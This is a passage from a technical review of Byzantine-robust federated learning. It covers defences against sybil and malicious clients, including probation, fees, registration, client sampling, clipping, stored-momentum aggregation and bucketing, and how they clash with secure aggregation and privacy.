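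If probation lasts 1,000 rounds and an attacker is caught ten rounds after becoming trusted, it can attack as a trusted participant in about 1 per cent of rounds. But an honest volunteer who leaves after 900 rounds never becomes trusted. The system also limits newcomers to half the number of trusted participants. With 20 trusted participants, an attacker could fill all ten newcomer places and keep honest newcomers out, although it would have to do the computation for all ten.

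In Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues also start each new peer's score at zero, so an honest newcomer must do useful work before it can have any influence.

### Charging for entry

A fee can discourage players from taking new names, but Friedman and Resnick show that one fee may not suit everyone. Suppose money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones, and each player has a 10 per cent chance of leaving after each period (r = 0.1). A wealthy player gains 1 by defecting and has a 90 per cent chance of staying and having to pay for a new name. The fee must therefore be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111, to deter that player. A poor player expects to gain at most 10 from taking part, so this fee would keep the player out. In distributed training, a fee could likewise exclude volunteers without stopping a well-funded attacker.

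### Registering participants

Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering every participant in advance, perhaps with identification. This is practical for a group of hospitals, but harder for a system open to anyone with a phone. Registration can also include technical checks. *Agora* (2026), a system for training language models over the internet, can verify that a new participant is running an unmodified copy of its software. This check would reject an honest participant who has improved the software, and it would not stop an attacker from running the unmodified software on false data. Every participant must also download the current model before starting, which takes a long time if the model is large.

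People can register without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community. The person creates a new cryptographic key, disguises it and proves their real identity to an intermediary. If the intermediary has not already given that person a pseudonym, it signs the disguised key. The person then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a key that the intermediary has never seen.

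This limits sybils and returning attackers, but people could still borrow or buy others' identities. It also lets the server link all of a participant's updates, even without knowing the participant's real name. An attacker who takes over a registered worker also gets that worker's permanent name and good record.

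## Honest clients that miss rounds, hold unusual data or hide their updates

The server can misjudge a client from its record even if no client changes its identity or switches between being honest and Byzantine. In federated learning, an honest client may miss most rounds, which leaves gaps in its record. Its data may be unlike anyone else's, which makes its record look like an attacker's. It may also encrypt its updates, so the server may have nothing to record.

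### A Byzantine majority by chance

As in the earlier example from *DROP*, attackers can outnumber honest clients in a random sample even if they are a small minority overall. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server draws five at random each round. The chance that attackers have a majority, meaning at least three of the five, is 5.3 per cent in any one round. Over 100 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is 99.6 per cent.

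| Clients sampled | Byzantine majority in one round | At least one in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | almost certain |
| 5 | 5.3% | 99.6% |
| 11 | 0.75% | 53% |
| 23 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

One such round can ruin the model, because the attackers' vectors can be as long as they like. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how many clients the server should sample to avoid this. Let the aggregation rule tolerate b̂ Byzantine clients in a sample of n̂. With probability at least q, no sample in T rounds contains more than b̂ if n̂ is at least

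ln(T/(1 − q)) / D(b̂/n̂, b/n).

Here b/n is the Byzantine fraction of all clients, and D(u, v) = u ln(u/v) + (1 − u) ln((1 − u)/(1 − v)) measures how far apart two fractions are. For 100 rounds and q = 0.99, the formula requires 45 of the 100 clients. This bound is cautious, because the direct calculation in the table shows that 23 are enough.

Sampling many clients uses much of the communication that sampling was meant to save. An error of order (b̂/n̂)(σ²/K + ζ²) also remains, where K is the number of gradient steps each client takes per round. ζ² measures how much honest clients' data differ, as the average squared distance between their true gradients and the mean of those gradients. The error depends on b̂/n̂, the fraction of Byzantine clients that the rule must tolerate, which is 22/45 = 0.49 here, rather than on the true fraction of 0.2. Sampling more clients lowers the error, but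 Allouah and colleagues find that the improvement levels off.

### Limiting the damage: Byz-VR-MARINA-PP

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, accept that attackers will sometimes have a majority and limit what they can do with it. In their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, the server keeps a running estimate g of the gradient. Most rounds go like this:

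1. The server moves the model from x to x′ = x − γg and samples a few clients.
2. Each client computes its gradient at both x and x′ on the same small batch and sends the difference.
3. The server clips the differences, shortening any that is longer than 2L|x′ − x|. L measures how quickly the gradient can change, so an honest difference is at most half this long.
4. The server combines the clipped differences with a robust rule and adds the result to g.

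Suppose the loss is ½x², so L = 1, and the model moves from 2.0 to 1.9. The gradient estimate g is 2.0, and an honest client sends −0.1, the change in its gradient, which would bring g to 1.9. If every sampled client is Byzantine and sends 1,000, the server clips each value to 0.2 and g becomes 2.2. Without clipping, g would become 1,002. The clipping limit also shrinks as training converges and the steps get shorter.

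Errors in g can still add up, so with a small probability p the server requests gradients from a larger sample of clients, computed over all their data, and replaces g with their robust aggregate. In the example with 20 attackers, this sample needs more than 40 clients to guarantee an honest majority.

Malinovsky and colleagues prove that the method converges even if the server samples one client at a time and that client may be Byzantine. If honest clients have the same data, the squared gradient falls to zero in proportion to 1/T. Otherwise, an error of order αζ²/p remains.

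Dividing by a small p makes the error bound much larger. To keep the average workload low, Malinovsky and colleagues suggest setting p no higher than the share of clients sampled or the share of a client's data in one batch. With batches of 32 from 3,200 examples, p is 0.01, so the error bound is about 100 times αζ². The largest step the theorem allows also shrinks roughly in proportion to p. Allouah and colleagues say this error is far from optimal when clients hold a lot of data.

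In one test, Malinovsky and colleagues trained a logistic regression model with 15 honest clients and five Byzantine ones, sampling four per round. The attackers behaved honestly unless they had a majority in a round, in which case they pushed the model back towards its starting point. The model stayed near that point without clipping but converged to the exact solution with it.

Tracking past behaviour would do little against this "shift-back" attack. By direct calculation, each attacker misbehaves in only about a tenth of the rounds it attends, so even if the server recognised every attack, the attacker's undiscounted beta reputation would settle near 0.9.

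Variance reduction of this kind works poorly on neural networks, so Malinovsky and colleagues also tried clipping the difference between each client's momentum and the previous aggregate. On MNIST, this version withstood the shift-back attack, while the same robust rules failed without clipping. Malinovsky and colleagues have not proved that this version converges.

### Remembering absent clients: DeMoA

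*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (September 2025) uses a record of each client to prevent a Byzantine majority among the vectors being aggregated. In its algorithm, DeMoA, the server stores a running average of each client's gradients. Each round, it applies the robust aggregation rule to all the stored averages, including those of absent clients. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine, only 20 of the 100 averages are false, even in a round where all five sampled clients are Byzantine.

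The server samples each client with probability p. If a is the weight on the newest gradient g_i, client i's stored vector m_i changes as follows:

- if the client takes part, m_i ← (1 − ap)m_i + a g_i;
- if it is absent, m_i ← (1 − ap)m_i.

With a = 0.9 and p = 0.1, a stored vector shrinks by 9 per cent per round. After ten missed rounds 39 per cent of it is left, and after 50 rounds less than 1 per cent is left. A returning client adds nine-tenths of its new gradient, which makes up for the shrinkage on average.

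However, this makes honest vectors differ according to when each client last took part. If every gradient is exactly 1, the stored values average 1 but have a standard deviation of 0.65, or 0.21 with a = 0.1. Attackers can hide in this variation just as they hide in noise.

The paper argues that the alternative, leaving an absent client's average unchanged, would vary even more. This argument wrongly adds the variances of two errors that partly cancel. In the example, averages left unchanged during absences would all settle at exactly 1. The experiments do not include this alternative, so they cannot show which version works better in practice.

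DeMoA's theorem gives a lasting error of order cαζ², where c is a constant that depends on the robust rule. Unlike the error of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, this error does not grow when fewer clients take part. Training takes longer, however, because the main part of the remaining error falls as 1/√(pT), so sampling a tenth of the clients takes about ten times as many rounds. The theorem also requires every client to take part in the first round.

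Its limit on the number of attackers can be very strict. With the paper's example value of c = 10, and with a = 0.9 and p = 0.1, at most about 0.2 per cent of clients may be Byzantine, even under favourable assumptions about their data. Lowering a relaxes the limit.

The experiments went far beyond this limit, with five Byzantine clients out of 25. The clients trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an average of about 2.5 taking part in each round. Attackers outnumbered honest participants in about 7 per cent of rounds, according to a direct calculation. When the server applied centred clipping only to the clients it had sampled, training collapsed in the first epoch, with or without momentum. DeMoA trained steadily and had the highest final accuracy in most tests. The momentum version of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP usually avoided collapse too, but it was less accurate and sometimes failed when clients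 held different data.

DeMoA did poorly with some other robust rules. The tests also did not include an attack aimed at the stored vectors. Such an attack is worth testing because a false vector stays in the server's memory after its sender leaves.

DeMoA sends no extra messages, but it needs memory to store a vector for each client. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so each vector takes about 45 megabytes. The total is 1.1 gigabytes for 25 clients and 45 terabytes for a million phones. Like any method that keeps a record of each client, DeMoA also rules out anonymous participation.

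### Attendance records and anonymous clients

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates*, keep no records of individual clients because phones join and leave. Each round, the server splits the updates into two groups by direction, rejects the smaller group if the two differ enough, and takes the median of the remaining updates. It then compares this median with a running average of past results. If the two point in opposing directions, the server discards the round, and if they partly disagree, it takes a shorter step.

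They tested the method with 100 clients, 34 of them malicious, and sampled 20 per round. Attackers would have a majority in about 2.7 per cent of rounds. When the attackers labelled all their MNIST images as one class, the method's error averaged 1.5 per cent over the last ten rounds, compared with 11.1 per cent for the median alone and 42.8 per cent for Krum. The errors of both the median and Krum also varied widely from round to round, which fits with some rounds having many attackers.

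In the published algorithm, the server adds the new result to the running average before comparing the two, so a large malicious result can pass the check. Suppose the average is 1 and attackers with a majority produce −10. With the paper's equal weights, the average becomes −4.5, which has the same sign as −10, so the server accepts the round and takes a full step in the wrong direction. Comparing the result with the old average would fix this. The method also ignores who sent each message, so Theorem II still applies to it.

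FLARE's published algorithm changes every client's reputation each round, even if the client was absent. If a reputation is below half the trust threshold, the algorithm subtracts 0.15 from it. With a threshold of 0.5, an honest client whose reputation drops to 0.24 after a bad test would reach zero after missing two rounds. Younesi and colleagues also make selection depend on reputation, so the client may rarely get a chance to recover.

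### When an honest total drifts in a straight line

ByzantineSGD can mistake an honest client with unusual data for an attacker. The client's true gradient may differ from the average by the same vector in every round, so the sum of its gradients drifts as an attacker's does.

In the earlier example with 100 workers, V = 1 and 10,000 rounds, an honest client whose data shift its gradient by 0.5 crosses the published threshold of 1,841 at about round 3,700, the same point as an attacker with the same shift.

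To keep that client for the whole run, the server would have to raise the threshold by 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000, which would let an attacker add a shift of about 0.68 per round instead of 0.18. More seriously, longer training would no longer fix this. Over a million rounds, the permitted shift would fall to 0.02 with the original threshold but only to 0.52 with the raised one. Worker momentum doesn't remove such a lasting difference either.

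### The error floor for unlike data

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove that no algorithm can solve this problem in general. For any algorithm, there are honest clients with different data for which the excess loss stays at least of order

αζ²/μ,

where μ is again the minimum curvature of the loss. More rounds do not reduce it, and neither do records, because the bound covers algorithms that remember everything.

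A small change to the earlier two-world example shows why. In the new version, 90 clients send x in every round and the other ten always send x − 3.16. In one world, all 100 are honest and the ten have unusual data, so the best model is x = 0.316. In the other, the ten are Byzantine and the best model is x = 0. Every client sends the same messages in both worlds, so the server can no longer tell the worlds apart by counting each client's large messages.

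The server is wrong in one of the worlds whether it removes the ten clients or keeps them, and the excess losses are the same as before.

The floor can disappear if one model fits every client's data. Each honest client's gradient then shrinks to zero as training converges, its total stops drifting, and a persistent attacker stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks are often close to this situation. Their theorem assumes that the average squared difference between honest gradients and their mean is at most B² times the squared length of that mean. It also requires B² to be below 1/(60cα). With c = 1 and a tenth of workers Byzantine (α = 0.1), B² must be below 1/6, so the typical difference must be less than about 41 per cent of the mean gradient's length. Clients with very different tasks would not meet this condition.

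### Bucketing

The error of a robust rule can be far above the floor. If six honest clients send 1 and five send −1, the mean is 0.09 but the median is 1, so the median ignores five clients even though nobody is attacking. Bucketing reduces this problem. The server shuffles the messages, averages them in groups of s and applies the robust rule to the averages. With s = 2, many pairs contain one client of each kind and average to zero.

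Averaging messages in groups of s divides the squared differences between honest messages by s, on average. But one attacker can corrupt its group's average, so the Byzantine fraction can also rise by a factor of s. With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, groups of two give ten averages, of which up to four may be false. Groups of three give only seven averages, so four false ones would be a majority.

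Karimireddy and colleagues tested groups of two on MNIST with clients that held different digits. The first test had no attackers, but some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, five of 25 workers copied one honest worker's messages so that its data counted too much. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | With bucketing | Copying attack | With bucketing |
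|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The copying attack is also hard to detect from clients' records, because each copier's history is identical to an honest client's. FoolsGold would flag the similarity, but it would penalise the honest client along with its copiers.

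Bucketing groups clients at random, so similar clients can land in the same group. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) notes that bucketing therefore cannot guarantee smaller differences in every round, and that attackers can do the most damage in rounds where the differences do not shrink. The paper recommends averaging each message with its nearest neighbours instead, and reports a consistently smaller error in its experiments.

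### How often servers exclude honest clients

These tests measure accuracy, not how many honest clients with rare data the server excluded, but accuracy still gives some idea of the harm. In the test with rare digits and no attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues found that models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. Clients with the other digits took part in training but had almost no influence on the model.

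Bouchiha and Blanc's reputation tests come closest to measuring how often honest workers are excluded. When workers held different data, the filters that caught most attackers also flagged 26 to 41 per cent of honest workers. These figures don't separate workers with unusual data from the rest, so they can't show how much higher the rate is for those workers. A worker with unusual data would probably fail the same test repeatedly, in which case a long record would be stronger but misleading evidence that it is an attacker.

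FLARE's partial weights make exclusion less abrupt, but the client's data still count for less.

### When the server sees only the sum

An individual update can reveal information about the client's data. Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients have updates of 1 and 2 and agree on 17, they send 18 and −15, and the server still gets the correct total of 3. Real protocols choose the random numbers so that each message on its own looks meaningless.

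Suppose the four workers from the first example, which sent 1, 2, 3 and −46, use this method. The server learns only that the sum is −40. It may detect that something is wrong, but it cannot compute a median, add to any worker's running total or identify which worker sent the bad value. DeMoA has the same problem, because it needs each client's own vector and keeps it on the server between rounds. Clipping on the client's side does not solve this, since a Byzantine client can skip it.

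The server could judge whole rounds, as Assumpcao and Villas do, but this blames honest participants for a bad round. It could also use secure aggregation within small groups and compare the group averages, much like bucketing. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, about 36 per cent of random pairs contain an attacker, but 68 per cent of groups of five do. The median of the group averages works only if most groups contain no attacker, so the groups must be small, and each client's update is then hidden among very few others.

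The server can still build a record for each client from group averages if it reshuffles the groups every round and adds each group's average to the totals of all its members. In the earlier example with individual updates, a shift of 0.2 per round added up to 80 after 400 rounds, against typical noise of 20. In a group of five, the attacker shifts the average by only 0.04 per round, so the shift takes 2,000 rounds to add up to 80, again against typical noise of 20. In general, groups of k take k times as many rounds. But these totals also gradually reveal each honest client's average update, which is part of what secure aggregation is meant to hide.

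Secure shuffling hides who sent each update, but not the update itself. Li and colleagues designed their method to work with shuffling, so it does not require client identities. The server can compute medians and compare updates within a round, but it cannot keep a record of each client's behaviour. Clients can still average their own gradients before sending them.

FLARE keeps both the names and the individual updates, but before sending its update, each client limits it to length C and then adds random noise with standard deviation Cσ′ to every entry. The value of σ′ sets the level of privacy. For a model with 270,000 parameters and σ′ = 1, the noise is about 520 times as long as the update. Even if a client's true update never changes, two successive noisy versions will be almost perpendicular, so FLARE's consistency score would give almost no information about a single round.

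Adding up each client's updates over many rounds helps because the noise partly cancels. If two clients send updates in the same direction, the shared part of their totals contributes as much to their inner product as the noise does after about 520 rounds. As with group averages, the server benefits from the long record by undoing some of the clients' privacy.

The server could avoid this by running its tests on encrypted updates. Younesi and colleagues cite DDFed, which uses fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting them. They note that it slows aggregation, and they think cryptographic defences are often too slow for large real-time systems.
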